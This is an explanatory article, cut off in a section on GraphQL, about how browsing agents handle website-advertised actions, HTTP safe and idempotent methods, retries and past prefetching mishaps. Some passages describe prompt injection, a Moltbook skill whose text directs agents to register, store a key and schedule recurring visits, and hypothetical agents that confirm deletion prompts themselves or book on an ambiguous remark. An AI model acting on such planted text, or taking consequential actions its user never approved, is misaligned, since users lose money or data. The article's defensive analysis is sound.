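# How browsing agents should treat actions that websites advertise to them

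## What does it mean for a website to advertise an action to an agent?

A browsing agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them for a user. It may be part of the browser, a browser extension, or a separate program with its own browser. People use them to find flights, fill in forms and shop. Most web pages are designed for people, so an agent usually has to infer what a button does from text and layout. Since 2025, browser makers and online shops have worked on a more direct method, in which a site publishes a list of the actions an agent can take there.

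An advertised action is an operation that a website offers to an agent through a link, form, tool, file or text. Some advertised actions only fetch information. Others change state, which is the data stored on the server, such as orders, messages, accounts and settings. A side effect is a change of state, or an effect in the world, that a request causes. A consequential action is one that is costly, hard to reverse or affects other people, such as buying a ticket, deleting a photo album or posting in someone's name. An agent can do its user serious harm by mistaking a consequential action for a harmless one, but it saves no time if it asks about every step. Agent developers therefore must decide what counts as evidence that an action is harmless, and when the agent should act, ask or refuse.

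### From request to changed record

Google Chrome Labs' demonstration page *WebMCP* shows two ways an agent can use the same booking widget when a user types "Book me Tuesday at 2pm". In the first, the agent reads the page's underlying structure and guesses what each element means from its labels, class names and shape. In the second, the page offers an operation named `bookSlot`, which reserves a 30-minute consultation and needs a date, a time, a name and an email address.

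The agent picks `bookSlot` and fills in the four values. The user gave only a day and an hour, so the agent has to ask for the name and address or take them from what it already knows. The page's code sends the values to the booking service, the server stores a reservation, and the agent receives a result, which it reports to the user. Until the values are sent, the user can close the tab without changing the calendar. Afterwards, nobody else can take the slot, and removing the booking requires a second operation, which the site may not offer.

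When an agent takes an advertised action, it usually acts with the user's own authority. Victor Huang of Microsoft prepared the slides *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (2025) for a group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards. Huang assumed that an agent can inherit the user's identity from the browser, hold personal details that may include payment information, and see context from several websites at once. If these assumptions hold, a server has little way to tell a booking the user wanted from one the agent made by mistake.

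### The forms an offer can take

Links and forms are the oldest way for a website to advertise an action. A shop's page may contain the link `<a href="/cart">View cart</a>` and a form that begins `<form action="/orders" method="post">` and ends with a button labelled "Place order". The markup gives the address and type of each request, but the labels are written for people, and an agent has to interpret them much as a person would.

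Schema.org is a shared vocabulary that sites use to describe their content to search engines and other programs. A restaurant can add a `potentialAction` of the type `ReserveAction` to its page, along with the web address where a program can make the reservation. Visitors do not normally see this markup.

Some services publish their operations separately from any page. An OpenAPI file is a machine-readable description of a web service, with entries such as `DELETE /orders/{id}` and the summary "Cancel an order". The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard by which servers offer tools to AI systems. A tool is a named function with a description and defined inputs. An agent that connects to a shop's MCP server can request the list of tools and find `cancel_order`, with a sentence about its purpose and one input, the order number. The unofficial guide *WebMCP* notes a drawback of bypassing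 the page, as both routes do, which is that the developer has to reproduce the user's login and current state on a server. WebMCP, a proposed browser interface, puts tools such as `bookSlot` into the page instead.

An offer can also be prose alone. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant built around "skills", which are text files of instructions that an AI system can load. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, issued its own skill. One copy of Moltbook's `skill.md` gives the service's address, commands for saving the files to the agent's machine, and a rule that every agent must register. In another copy, Moltbook's operators ask the agent to send its user a link, so that the user can verify an email address and post a tweet to activate the account. They also ask the agent to add Moltbook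 to its periodic task list so that it keeps returning.

An agent that follows this text creates an account, stores a password-like key and commits itself to future visits. The format does not distinguish these steps from those that only read a feed. The *Moltbook* page on ClawHub, a skill registry, flagged the skill as suspicious, partly because the registry entry listed no required credentials, although agents following the instructions had to obtain and store a key.

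Prose offers also resemble prompt injection, which is text in a page or tool that an AI system wrongly follows as an instruction. The risk exists because language models process instructions and data as a single sequence of text, as Google (2026) explains in its guidance on tool security. A user who installs Moltbook's skill on purpose has asked for its instructions, but would not have asked for them if the agent had found them on a page it opened to check a train time.

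### How WebMCP works

A page that uses WebMCP runs JavaScript that registers each tool with the browser. The call, `document.modelContext.registerTool()`, supplies a name, a plain-language description, an input schema (a formal list of the values the tool accepts) and a function to execute. *Imperative API* (2026), Klepper and Beaufort's documentation of the interface for Chrome, gives the example of `book_flight`, which takes a flight's ID and the number of passengers. The site can also attach hints, such as "read-only", but nothing enforces them.

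An agent then requests the list of tools from the browser, chooses one and supplies arguments that fit the schema. The browser runs the site's function inside the page, and the function returns a result. A second version of WebMCP needs no JavaScript. The developer adds attributes such as `toolname` and `tooldescription` to an ordinary HTML form, and the browser presents the form as a tool.

The function runs in the page, so it runs in the user's signed-in session. Access to that session was one motive for the design. According to notes from the W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group, the idea came from Alex Nahas, an engineer at Amazon, which had built an MCP server with thousands of tools. MCP had adopted an authorization standard that most of Amazon's internal services did not support. Employees were already signed in through their browsers, so Nahas built an extension that let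 pages offer tools under that login.

The same notes describe a drawback of this convenience. With MCP, an AI company or its customer chooses in advance which servers to connect to, but with WebMCP, any site the user visits can register tools. When the group wrote its notes in early 2026, the design had no permission prompt like the one browsers show before a site can use the camera. An agent therefore can't assume that someone has vetted a tool just because a site offers it.

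Shopify, which hosts online shops, already runs WebMCP at scale. According to Shopify's *Web MCP tools*, every storefront built with its Liquid template language offers tools for searching the catalogue, editing the cart and moving to checkout. These tools act on the shopper's live session, so the agent's changes appear in the cart the shopper is looking at. `update_cart` sets the cart to exactly the items the agent sends and removes any it leaves out. An agent that tried to add a pair of socks by sending only the socks would therefore remove everything else, which the word "update" doesn't imply. As a safeguard, the tool changes nothing if the shopper has changed the cart since the agent last read it.

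A form or an OpenAPI file specifies the request type, but an agent can't learn it from a WebMCP tool alone. When the agent calls the tool's named function, the site's code determines which requests, if any, to send to the server.

### Where the proposal stands

Engineers from Microsoft and Google edit the Web Machine Learning Community Group's specification, *WebMCP*. It is a Draft Community Group Report, a status that any W3C community group can give its work. *WebMCP* states that it is neither a W3C Standard nor on the track to become one. The text is still changing. Lumar, which checks whether sites are ready for agents, cites a revision of 24 November 2026.

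Chrome has offered WebMCP since version 149 as an origin trial, a time-limited program for trying experimental features on live sites (Google, 2026). Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, planned the trial for versions 149 to 156 and estimated a general release in 157. Klepper and Beaufort's page still carried the origin-trial label when they updated it on 26 November 2026. As of early November, the unofficial guide also listed a trial in Microsoft Edge and support in OpenAI's ChatGPT desktop app.

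Older tutorials use the interface's previous name, `navigator.modelContext`. In *Question* (2026), the W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews new web features, recommended `document.modelContext` in May 2026 because a set of tools belongs to one loaded document, whereas `navigator` represents the browser. Chromium removed the old name in July, as Mozilla's *Sync PR 61186* records. The new name reflects that a page's tools are available only until the user moves to another page, which is why Shopify advises agents to fetch the list again after each navigation.

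Browser makers disagree about whether websites need a special way to advertise actions to agents. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) reports that Apple's Safari team formally opposed WebMCP in June 2026. The team argued that a site whose actions confuse agents should improve its HTML and its ARIA labels, which describe page elements to screen readers, so that disabled users benefit too. Farolino (2026), one of the specification's editors, replied in August that the leading AI companies had all settled on tools after struggling with buttons and menus, and cited developers' tests in which tool calls ran four to five times faster than operating the interface. The TAG had not reached a formal position by then.

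Farolino's evidence supports the claim that tools make agents faster and less clumsy. Another part of Safari's objection, which hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* reproduces, is that agents must choose and interpret tools using only a name and a few words of ordinary language, which can be ambiguous. Farolino's evidence has less bearing on this point, because an agent that no longer has to search for the right button must still work out what the tool does.

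### The finalizeCart example

Huang's slides contain a small case of this difficulty. A user wants to look at the final contents of a shopping cart. The shop offers a tool named `finalizeCart`. The name could mean "review the cart" or "complete the purchase". A registration for such a tool might read:

```
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "finalizeCart",
  description: "Finalize the items in the shopping cart.",
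  inputSchema: { type: "object", properties: {} },
  execute: async () => { /* the shop's own code */ }
});
```

The browser gives the agent the action's name, description and schema, but not the body of `execute`, where the shop either displays a summary or charges a card. If the agent expects a summary and the code charges the card, the user has bought something they only meant to look at.

Huang called the result a "tri-party ambiguity" because it involves the user, the agent's developer and the website's operator. The user asked for one thing and got another. The developer built a system that failed to infer the right meaning, and may be responsible for that. The operator chose the tool's name. Huang asked whether operators should have to test their names and descriptions with different agents and in different languages, or could simply blame the agent for misreading the tool. Huang's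 slides leave the question open and describe the case as not really a security concern. No attacker is involved, and all three parties may have acted in good faith, so defences against malicious sites would not prevent the purchase. By December 2025, the group had merged a document by Huang on security and privacy into its repository, according to minutes published by the W3C (2025).

Better names help an agent choose the right action. Shopify covers the same functions with `get_cart`, which returns the cart's contents; `proceed_to_checkout`, which takes the shopper to the checkout page; and `complete_checkout`, which places the order after the shopper confirms it. If a user wants to see the cart, the obvious choice is `get_cart`.

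A clearly named action may still be one the user doesn't want. The same storefront offers `cancel_cart`, which removes everything from the cart, to every agent that arrives, whatever its user came for. An offer shows that an action is possible, but the agent can't learn from the site whether the user wants it.

Even a site that describes its tools well can make the gap easy to overlook. Google's *Build your user's agentic workflows with WebMCP tools* (2026), a guide for web developers, includes a sample conversation in which a user narrows a list of flights to three and says, "The morning one on Delta looks good." The agent looks up the flight, calls `book_flight` and reports that it has made the booking. The user may well have meant "book it", but people also say that a flight looks good before they check the price of a bag or ask a colleague. The guide recommends tying approval of a consequential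 action to the exact plan, yet its sample conversation has no such step.

A partial remedy is to check the planned action against the user's request before running it. Security advice from Google (2026) describes "critics", separate language models that check whether a tool's name and arguments match what the user asked for, usually without seeing the untrusted content that might have misled the agent. A critic could catch an agent that tries to call `cancel_cart` when the user asked to see the total. It would be less useful with `finalizeCart`, because it would have to interpret the same ambiguous name as the agent.

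## What do HTTP's safe and idempotent methods promise?

A site's developers decide what an action name such as `finalizeCart` means. The request that carries the action to the server uses HTTP, the protocol through which browsers and servers exchange messages. Every HTTP request begins with a method, a word such as GET or POST that indicates what the client (the program sending the request) is asking the server to do. Unlike an action name, a standard method should mean the same thing at every web address, although each address can refuse methods it doesn't support.

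*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), also known as RFC 9110, contains the current definitions of two properties that matter to an agent. Some HTTP methods are safe, and some are idempotent. RFCs are numbered documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes internet standards and related material.

### The two definitions

A method is safe if its meaning is essentially read-only. The client does not ask for or expect any change of state on the server. The IETF adds that reasonable use of a safe method should not cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden on the server.

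A method is idempotent if several identical requests have the same intended effect as one. Let *f*(*s*) be the state a request is meant to produce when the server starts in state *s*. A safe request has *f*(*s*) = *s*, and an idempotent request has *f*(*f*(*s*)) = *f*(*s*). Every safe method is therefore idempotent, but the first request with an idempotent method can still change the server's state a great deal.

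The table uses "resource" for anything that has a web address, such as a page, an order or a photo.

| Method | What the client asks the server to do | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | Send the current version of the resource | Yes | Yes |
| HEAD | Send the information about the resource that would accompany it, without the content | Yes | Yes |
| OPTIONS | Describe the methods and other options available | Yes | Yes |
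| QUERY | Run the query in the request's body and return the result | Yes | Yes |
| POST | Process the enclosed data in whatever way the resource defines | No | No |
| PUT | Create the resource, or replace it with the enclosed version | No | Yes |
| PATCH | Change part of the resource | No | No |
| DELETE | Remove the resource from its address | No | Yes |

IANA, which keeps the internet's registers of names and numbers, maintains the official list, the *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP) Method Registry* (2014). It has the same two columns and includes many rarer methods.

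A "no" in the table means the method gives no guarantee. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) marks POST as "potentially no" in both columns, because a POST may carry a search, a forum message or a purchase, and the client can't tell which from the method.

### What the client asks for and what the server does

Whether a method is safe depends on what the client requests, so GET is still safe if the server changes its own data in response. RFC 9110 gives two examples. Most servers log every request, which counts as safe even though the log could eventually fill the disk and crash the server. Clicking an advertisement often charges the advertiser's account. In both cases the client did not ask for the extra behaviour and "cannot be held accountable for it".

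A hotel's site might count visits to a room's page and use the count to set prices. An agent that opens the page has still asked only to read it.

It is not always clear whether a request is safe. In a 2002 discussion on a W3C mailing list, Klyne called a page's visit counter "mostly harmless", but less so if the number is the price of a service. Klyne also gave the example of a company offering $1,000 to the millionth visitor to its site, which makes one page view worth money. Klyne could think of no technical way to tell these counters apart. Because today's definition includes the word "essentially", the people who build a site still have to make that judgement.

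"Reasonable use" is also a matter of judgement. One GET request for a hotel's price list should burden nobody, but using GET doesn't make it acceptable for an agent to request the list a thousand times a minute.

A safe request can still disclose private information. A GET request carries its details in the web address, and Reschke and colleagues point out that addresses are more likely than request bodies to end up in logs. Addresses may also end up in bookmarks. If an agent puts its user's passport number into a search address, it discloses the number even though the request is safe.

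### Who is responsible for what

Client developers have had duties under HTTP since at least 1996, when RFC 1945 described version 1.0 of the protocol. According to the relevant passage, which Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods* reproduces, client software "represents the user" on the internet, so its developers should let the user know about any action that might have an unexpected significance for the user or for others. By convention, GET and HEAD should never do more than retrieve something. Clients can then display other methods, such as POST, in a special way, so that the user notices a possibly unsafe action.

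RFC 2068, the 1997 specification of HTTP/1.1, defined idempotence. *Idempotent Methods*, a page in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia, reproduces the definition, which concerns the effect of "N > 0 identical requests" and lists GET, HEAD, PUT and DELETE as idempotent.

The link between safety and accountability also dates from this period. *The Safe Response Header Field* (Holtman, 1998) called a request "unsafe" if it caused side effects for which the user would be held accountable. RFC 2616, published in 1999, acknowledged that a server might produce side effects in response to a GET. But according to the passage that Reschke quoted in a later debate, the user had not requested those effects and so could not be held accountable for them.

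RFC 2616 (Fielding, *Hypertext Transfer Protocol*) kept the client's duty to inform the user but changed "should never" to "SHOULD NOT" in the rule about GET and HEAD. In the IETF's formal vocabulary, "SHOULD NOT" allows exceptions when there is a good reason.

*Architecture of the World Wide Web*, published by the W3C in 2004, states a related principle that agents do not incur obligations by retrieving a representation, which is the content a server sends for an address. "Agents" here includes people and software. For instance, opening a hotel's cancellation policy doesn't commit anyone to a booking. The principle covers only retrieval, so a user can still take on an obligation in another way, such as by signing a contract.

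*Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014) replaced RFC 2616 and was replaced by RFC 9110 in June 2022 (RFC Editor, 2022). The accountability clause now refers to "the client" where RFC 2616 referred to "the user". With a browsing agent, these are different parties, because the agent may follow a link that its user never saw. The clause covers only effects that the client did not request. It doesn't settle how the user, the agent's developer and the site's operator should share the blame for a POST that the agent sent by mistake, and a technical standard can't decide a legal dispute over such a request.

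Site owners have the strictest duty under the current rules. Some editing software puts the action into the address, as in `page?do=delete`. The IETF requires the owner to disable such an action when the request uses a safe method. Otherwise, a program that follows every link, perhaps to build a search index, will delete pages.

For clients, the HTTP specification recommends that a user agent distinguish safe from unsafe methods when it presents possible actions, so that the user can learn of an unsafe action before the request is sent. "User agent" means any program that initiates requests, whether or not a person is watching, so the recommendation covers browsing agents. The software consultancy thoughtbot read the 2014 text the same way, applying it to any software that makes web requests for a user. The IETF also notes that the distinction lets a client restrict automated unsafe requests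 while it processes untrusted content, such as an unfamiliar page that an agent is reading.

An agent can inform the user without showing a pop-up each time. Where HTTP requires a user to confirm an automated action, the IETF accepts a choice made in advance, an option set when the program runs, or avoiding the unsafe action. An agent could therefore comply by relying on standing permission, meaning approval given in advance for a whole class of actions. The standard doesn't specify how broad that permission may be.

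Developers have long argued about how far these duties extend. Reschke (2006), who later helped edit RFC 9110, held that a server that performs unsafe actions on GET has a bug, so if a browser fetched a link in advance and a shop shipped something as a result, that would be the shop's problem. Reschke also called a browser "buggy" if it let a page send a POST, PUT or DELETE without explicit user interaction. McCathieNevile of Opera, who quoted this view, did not think such a browser was buggy, but agreed that it could expose the user to a security risk.

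Another disagreement, in a 2007 exchange, was about what users understand. One participant argued that people know they can click links without fear. Zbarsky replied that people don't know GET from POST, and expect to be able to click anything without fear unless they have typed in a credit card number. If Zbarsky was right, telling users that "this action uses POST" would tell them little. The client has to translate the method into its likely consequence, such as "this will place an order".

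### Why an idempotent request can still do harm

Idempotence is meant to let clients repeat a request after a connection fails. Suppose a client sends a PUT and the connection closes before a response arrives. The client can open a new connection and send the same PUT again, because the intended result is the same whether or not the first request succeeded.

An agent can therefore retry an idempotent request, but it will make serious mistakes if it assumes that the request is harmless. If an agent sends `DELETE /albums/7` twice, the first request removes the album and the second finds nothing to remove. The responses may differ, but the album is gone after either one request or two, so DELETE is marked "yes" in the table even though the user has lost the album.

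How much the user loses from a DELETE request depends on the server. The IETF compares DELETE to the Unix command `rm`. The client asks the server to detach the resource from its address, and the server may or may not destroy the underlying data. A photo service could be using DELETE correctly whether it keeps the album in a recycle bin for a month or erases it immediately.

PUT can destroy information too, because the client asks the server to replace the whole resource. Shopify's `update_cart` tool works similarly. The first call removes whatever the agent left out, although repeating the same call does no further damage.

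Retrying an idempotent request can still undo someone else's change, because the definition covers only identical requests, not what other people do between them. Suppose an agent uses PUT to set a booking to two nights and gets no response. The user then phones the hotel and extends the stay to three. If the agent retries, it changes the booking back to two. HTTP's conditional requests can prevent this by letting a client ask the server to act only if the resource is still in the state the client last saw.

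A client should not automatically retry a request that uses a non-idempotent method, such as POST or PATCH, unless it can determine that the particular operation is idempotent or that the server never applied the original request. A proxy, which forwards requests for other programs, must not automatically retry these requests at all.

### A hotel booking that times out

Suppose an agent tries to book a room by sending `POST /bookings` with the dates and the guest's name, and the request times out. The request may never have reached the server, the server may still be processing it, or the server may have made the booking but failed to deliver its reply. The agent can't tell which happened from the timeout alone.

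Suppose there is a 70% chance that the booking went through. If the agent sends the POST again and the second request succeeds, there is a 70% chance that the user has two bookings. If the agent gives up, there is a 30% chance that the user has no room.

Whether to retry depends on how the harm of a duplicate booking, *D*, compares with the harm of having no room, *M*. A blind retry that succeeds has an expected harm of 0.7*D*, and giving up has an expected harm of 0.3*M*, so retrying is better only if *M* is more than about 2.3 times *D*. That might be true for the last room in town on the night before a wedding, but not for a non-refundable room in a city with many vacancies.

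If the retry also times out, trying again is riskier. If each attempt independently had a 70% chance of going through, the chance that at least one booking now exists is 1 − 0.3², or 91%, and a third attempt would probably create a duplicate. The IETF advises against automatically retrying a failed automatic retry, even when the request was suitable for the first retry.

The agent has three better options.

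If the agent already knew the booking number, it could send the full booking to `PUT /bookings/48213`. Repeating the request would replace the booking with an identical copy, so on a server that follows the standard, the risk of a duplicate from retrying would fall from 70% to zero. The hotel might still send two confirmation emails, because idempotence covers only the effect the client intended.

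Many hotels can't offer this option with their current systems because they assign the number only after they receive the booking. The IETF recommends POST for services that choose the address on the client's behalf. A hotel could still offer the option by issuing a number first and accepting the booking details afterwards.

**Attach an idempotency key.** Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a standard way to make a POST repeatable. The client generates a unique value and sends it with the request:

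```
POST /bookings HTTP/1.1
Host: hotel.example
Idempotency-Key: "8e03978e-40d5-43e8-bc93-6894a57f9324"
```

After a timeout, the client resends the request with the same key. If the server has already completed the booking, it should recognise the key and respond without making another booking. If it is still processing the first request, it should return a conflict error. It should reject a request that reuses the key with different contents.

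The key works only if the agent's software saves it along with the exact request. If a language model writes the booking request again from scratch, it might generate a new key, and the server would then process the request as a new booking. Or the model might keep the key but add a note about late arrival, which should produce an error. A server may also discard keys after a certain period, which it should publish.

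The proposal is not yet a standard. Version 08, dated 22 October 2026, is an active working-group draft that expires on 25 April 2027 unless the group replaces it sooner. The wording on how servers should answer a retry is still open for discussion. Companies such as Stripe and Adyen already use a header with this name, while PayPal uses a differently named header and Square puts the key in the request's body. Jena and colleagues warn that a client can't assume a server will respect the key without prior knowledge of that server. An agent that adds the header and retries on an unfamiliar hotel's site may therefore still be retrying blindly.

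The agent can first check the bookings page with `GET /bookings`, which is a safe request, and stop if the reservation is there. This is often the most practical option for a browsing agent because it needs only a page that many sites already provide for their customers.

A page that shows no booking is weaker evidence than a page that shows one. Suppose the page shows a completed booking 95% of the time and lags behind in the other 5%. With a 70% chance that the booking went through, the chance that it exists but doesn't appear is 0.7 × 0.05, or 3.5%. There is also a 30% chance that no booking exists, so the total chance of seeing none is 33.5%. If the agent sees no booking, there is therefore still about a 10% chance (3.5 ÷ 33.5) that one exists.

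An agent that checks once and retries only if the page is empty would cut its overall risk of a double booking from 70% to 3.5%. If it waits a few minutes and checks again before retrying, the risk should fall further, as long as the delay is temporary. For an expensive, non-refundable room, the agent could also tell the user what happened and only then try again.

None of these methods helps if the first request was wrong. If an agent books the wrong weekend, an idempotency key can prevent a duplicate booking, but it doesn't cancel the original one.

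### What QUERY lets a client know

Until recently, developers had to choose between GET and POST for searches that needed a lot of input. GET puts the search terms in the web address, which is an inefficient way to encode complex data. Some system along the route may also reject a long address, and developers often don't know the limit in advance, although the IETF recommends support for at least 8,000 bytes. Many developers therefore use POST, which can carry the input in the request body but, unlike GET, doesn't guarantee that the request only reads data.

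QUERY combines the two. The IETF published it as RFC 10008 in June 2026, with the status of Proposed Standard. It is the first new standard HTTP method since PATCH in 2010, according to InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026). A search for hotel rooms might look like this:

```
QUERY /rooms HTTP/1.1
Host: hotel.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

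city=Lisbon&from=2027-03-04&nights=2
```

If a developer sent the same body to the same address with POST, an agent would need specific knowledge of the site to know whether the request would list rooms or reserve one. With QUERY, the agent knows that the client is asking only for information and may repeat the request after a failure.

To solve part of this problem, Holtman had earlier proposed a header that a server could attach to its response to mark a POST as safe to repeat. Masinter (2002) recalled that most of the uses the HTTP working group had considered required this information only after the first request. That is early enough for a browser reloading a page of search results, but an agent deciding whether to consult its user needs the information before it sends the first request, and QUERY provides it at that point.

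HTTP already had three safe and idempotent methods of this general kind: PROPFIND, REPORT and SEARCH. They came from WebDAV, a set of extensions for editing files on web servers. Reschke and colleagues used the name SEARCH in early drafts but changed it, partly because the older methods relied on a generic XML format and partly because many people had "mixed feelings" about WebDAV.

An agent can find out whether an address supports QUERY by sending an OPTIONS request and reading the list of methods in the reply. It can also try a QUERY request. A server that doesn't support the method should return an error, so the agent requests no change either way.

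QUERY has the same limits as other safe methods. The server may store the query or its results at a new address for later use, which is a change the client didn't request. The method also doesn't restrict what the body can contain. One example in RFC 10008 uses SQL, a database language that can delete records as well as read them. A server that accepts SQL through QUERY must itself make sure it runs only commands that read.

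## Can an agent tell from the request method when to ask?

A browsing agent could use the request method to decide when to ask the user. It could send GET requests freely, since HTTP defines them as read-only, and get the user's approval before sending anything else. Ordinary code can apply this rule without a language model, so text on a malicious page can't persuade the agent to ignore it. But the rule protects the user only on websites that follow HTTP's definitions, and many websites don't follow them.

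### The Google Web Accelerator

On 4 May 2005, Google released a test version of Web Accelerator, a program that made web pages load faster. One technique was prefetching. While the user read a page, the program requested the pages linked from it, so they would be ready if the user clicked. It worked alongside the user's browser, so it could reach pages behind a login.

In the same week, the software company 37signals launched Backpack, an online organiser, and some customers reported that their pages were disappearing. *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), a post on the company's blog, Signal v. Noise, explains that the accelerator was in effect clicking every link on a page, including links such as "delete this". Hicks (2005), in *Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security*, reported that customers of Basecamp, another 37signals product, had also complained of deletions. 37signals blocked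 the accelerator within 30 minutes of finding the cause.

As a safeguard, 37signals' delete links ran JavaScript that showed the prompt "Are you sure you want to delete this?" when someone clicked them. The accelerator took the address from the link's markup and requested it directly, without clicking, so the prompt never appeared. A browsing agent that fetches addresses from a page's markup would bypass the prompt in the same way. An agent that clicks the link as a person would will trigger the prompt, but might then press "OK" itself.

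Some of the unwanted changes were milder. Hicks spoke to a programmer who could not stay signed in to a webmail account, apparently because the accelerator kept following the "sign out" link. ilia.ws' *google web accelerator and the dangers of prefetching* pointed out that prefetching a forum's links would mark every topic as read.

Google's accelerator checked a link's address as well as its method. Marissa Mayer, Google's director of consumer web, told Hicks that it skipped links with a question mark in the address. The part of an address after a question mark carries values to the server, as in `index.php?action=delete&id=2`, and Mayer expected a link that deleted something to have one. Many sites had begun to use addresses without question marks, such as `/delete/2/`. A commenter on Signal v. Noise suggested that this could explain why the accelerator had left the commenter's own test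 database alone while Backpack's customers lost pages. Mayer accepted that her assumption might be wrong and said Google would have to redesign the program if it was.

The blog post also explained how other developers could block the accelerator, which marked its prefetching requests with the header `X-Moz: prefetch`. A server could refuse any request that carried it. This apparently no longer worked with a new version that Google had released by October. Bainbridge (2005), in *Google Web Accelerator*, quotes a participant on a WordPress developers' mailing list who found that the new version did not mark its requests with the header. In the same discussion, Deaton (2005) quotes Google's help page, which said that the program prefetched only links that "should have no side effects". The page cited HTTP's definition of GET and added that in practice the program skipped encrypted pages and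 any address with a question mark.

Google stopped developing the accelerator in early 2008, according to Labnol's *Google Chrome Gets a Web Accelerator*. Its two exclusions would be of little use to an agent now, because most sites encrypt their pages and a hotel search usually puts the search terms after a question mark in the URL.

A Google employee who had not worked on the accelerator thought developers should have anticipated the problem. On the personal blog ImperialViolet (2005), the employee described an early wiki-like site with a "Delete this page" link at the bottom of each page. Google's crawler, the program that collects pages for its search index, followed the links and erased the site. The owner asked Google for the pages back, and the employee believed Google had recovered them from its crawl data. Developers responded by moving such links behind login pages, where crawlers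 couldn't reach them. Browsing agents do much of their work behind login pages, so they are more exposed to these links than search crawlers are.

### The dispute over blame

Willison (2005), in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, initially argued that the "SHOULD NOT" in RFC 2616, the HTTP specification of the time, permitted delete links that worked by GET if they were behind a login. After readers objected, Willison reconsidered. A malicious page can contain a link or image whose address deletes something on another site. If the visitor is signed in to that site, the browser may send the login with the request. A delete link that works by GET is therefore dangerous even if nobody uses an accelerator. Willison still thought the wording covered developers who had weighed such risks, but added that those who had overlooked them hadn't thought hard enough.

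Willison also learned that evening that POST alone doesn't prevent this attack. Browsers have since added some protection. By default, Chrome withholds login cookies from most POST requests that another site starts, but still sends them when someone follows an ordinary link. This protection relies on GET being safe, so it does little for a site that deletes things in response to GET requests. An agent takes the same risk when it follows a link from an unfamiliar page to a service where its user is signed in.

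In *Breaking the Web We Have*, Bicking argued that Google was at fault, regardless of the specification, because its accelerator broke pages that had worked before. Bicking explained that developers had chosen GET because an HTML link could send only a GET, while a POST needed a script or a form, and forms were awkward to fit into a page's design. Bicking wanted HTML to allow links that send a POST.

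Sivonen (2005) opposed that idea on a W3C mailing list because people have good reason to expect a link to be safe and a button to be possibly unsafe. In Sivonen's view, the accelerator worked correctly, the sites were broken, and Google was not responsible for the side effects. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, partly agreed. Fried told Hicks that deletions should technically use buttons, but thought Google needed to recognise that many sites depart from the standard.

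Bicking's argument matters more to an agent's developer, although Sivonen was right about what the specification required and RFC 9110 sets even stricter requirements for site owners. Customers lost their pages whichever company was at fault, and anyone who builds an agent today can foresee that some sites still make changes in response to GET requests.

Bicking (2005), in *Google at it again*, raised a case that better HTML would not solve. Opening an email is naturally a GET because the user is asking to read something, but the mail service should also mark the message as read. Suppose an agent opens 40 unread messages to find an invoice for a user. The user would not want 40 confirmation prompts, but may now overlook a message that no longer appears as new. The agent could restore the unread marks afterwards or search without opening the messages, but it could not work out either remedy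 from the GET method alone.

### Action links since 2005

Links that trigger actions are still common. Dubost (2011) quotes the developer Markus Ernst, whose application logs contained a considerable number of requests from robots that had followed links such as "Add to shopping cart" and "Remember this item".

Google's Gary Illyes similarly told website owners in 2024 that when they complained about Google crawling their sites too heavily, the cause was often links such as "add to cart" and "add to wishlist". According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2024), he wrote that this crawling used up server resources but did not otherwise cause problems. Swipe Insight's *Google's Gary Illyes Urges Disallowing Crawling of Action URLs* (2024) reports that he suggested either blocking these URLs in robots.txt or converting them to POST, but warned that some crawlers send POST requests too.

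Action parameters, the parts of an address that trigger such actions, were also among Google's main crawling problems of 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Top Crawling Challenges In 2025* (2026). Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Crawl Team Filed Bugs Against WordPress Plugins* puts them at roughly 25% of all crawl issues. Google's crawl team reported one such fault to WooCommerce, a plugin that adds a shop to a WordPress site, and WooCommerce soon fixed it. Crawl problems in two other plugins remained unfixed.

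The 25% is a share of the problems Google noticed, so it doesn't measure what fraction of all links change something. Illyes's reassurance applies to crawlers, not agents. A search crawler has no account and will never check out, so an item in its cart is harmless. If an agent follows the same link in its user's signed-in session, it adds the item to a cart that the user may later pay for without looking closely.

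### One-click unsubscribe

In bulk email, changing the request method can solve the problem when everyone agrees on the change. Many newsletters carry a `List-Unsubscribe` header containing a web address. Anti-spam software often fetches every address in a message's headers automatically, and the sender can't tell these requests from a reader's. If a GET request were enough to unsubscribe someone, the software would unsubscribe readers who wanted to stay.

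Senders at first returned a page with a confirmation button. *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* (Levine and Herkula, 2017) explains that a person would recognise the button and press it, but an automated system would not. This assumption was reasonable in 2017, but a browsing agent can read the page and press the button, so pressing it no longer shows that a person was present.

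Levine and Herkula's standard, also known as RFC 8058, lets a sender add a second header:

```
List-Unsubscribe: <https://news.example/unsubscribe/opaquepart>
List-Unsubscribe-Post: List-Unsubscribe=One-Click
```

When the reader chooses to unsubscribe, the mail program sends a POST to the address with the text `List-Unsubscribe=One-Click`, and the sender removes the reader without asking anything further. A GET to the same address can still open the confirmation page, so only the method and the text distinguish looking at the page from leaving the list.

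The standard forbids mail programs from sending this POST without the user's consent, but doesn't specify when or how to obtain it. A mail service could ask each time or rely on an earlier choice, such as a setting that unsubscribes the user from anything they report as junk. Requiring POST prevents accidental unsubscribes by scanners that only fetch URLs, but the request doesn't show whether the user wanted to leave the list.

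### POST requests that only read

Sites also use POST for requests that change nothing, which is the opposite error from an agent's point of view. One reason is that they use it for long searches, and QUERY is too new to have replaced POST for these. Sites that use some common formats send almost everything by POST.

GraphQL is a language in which a program describes exactly the data it wants from a service. A GraphQL service usually accepts all requests at one address, often by POST. In simplified form, two requests to a shop might have these bodies:

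```
query    { order(id: 48213) { status } }
mutation { cancelOrder(id: 48213) { status } }
```

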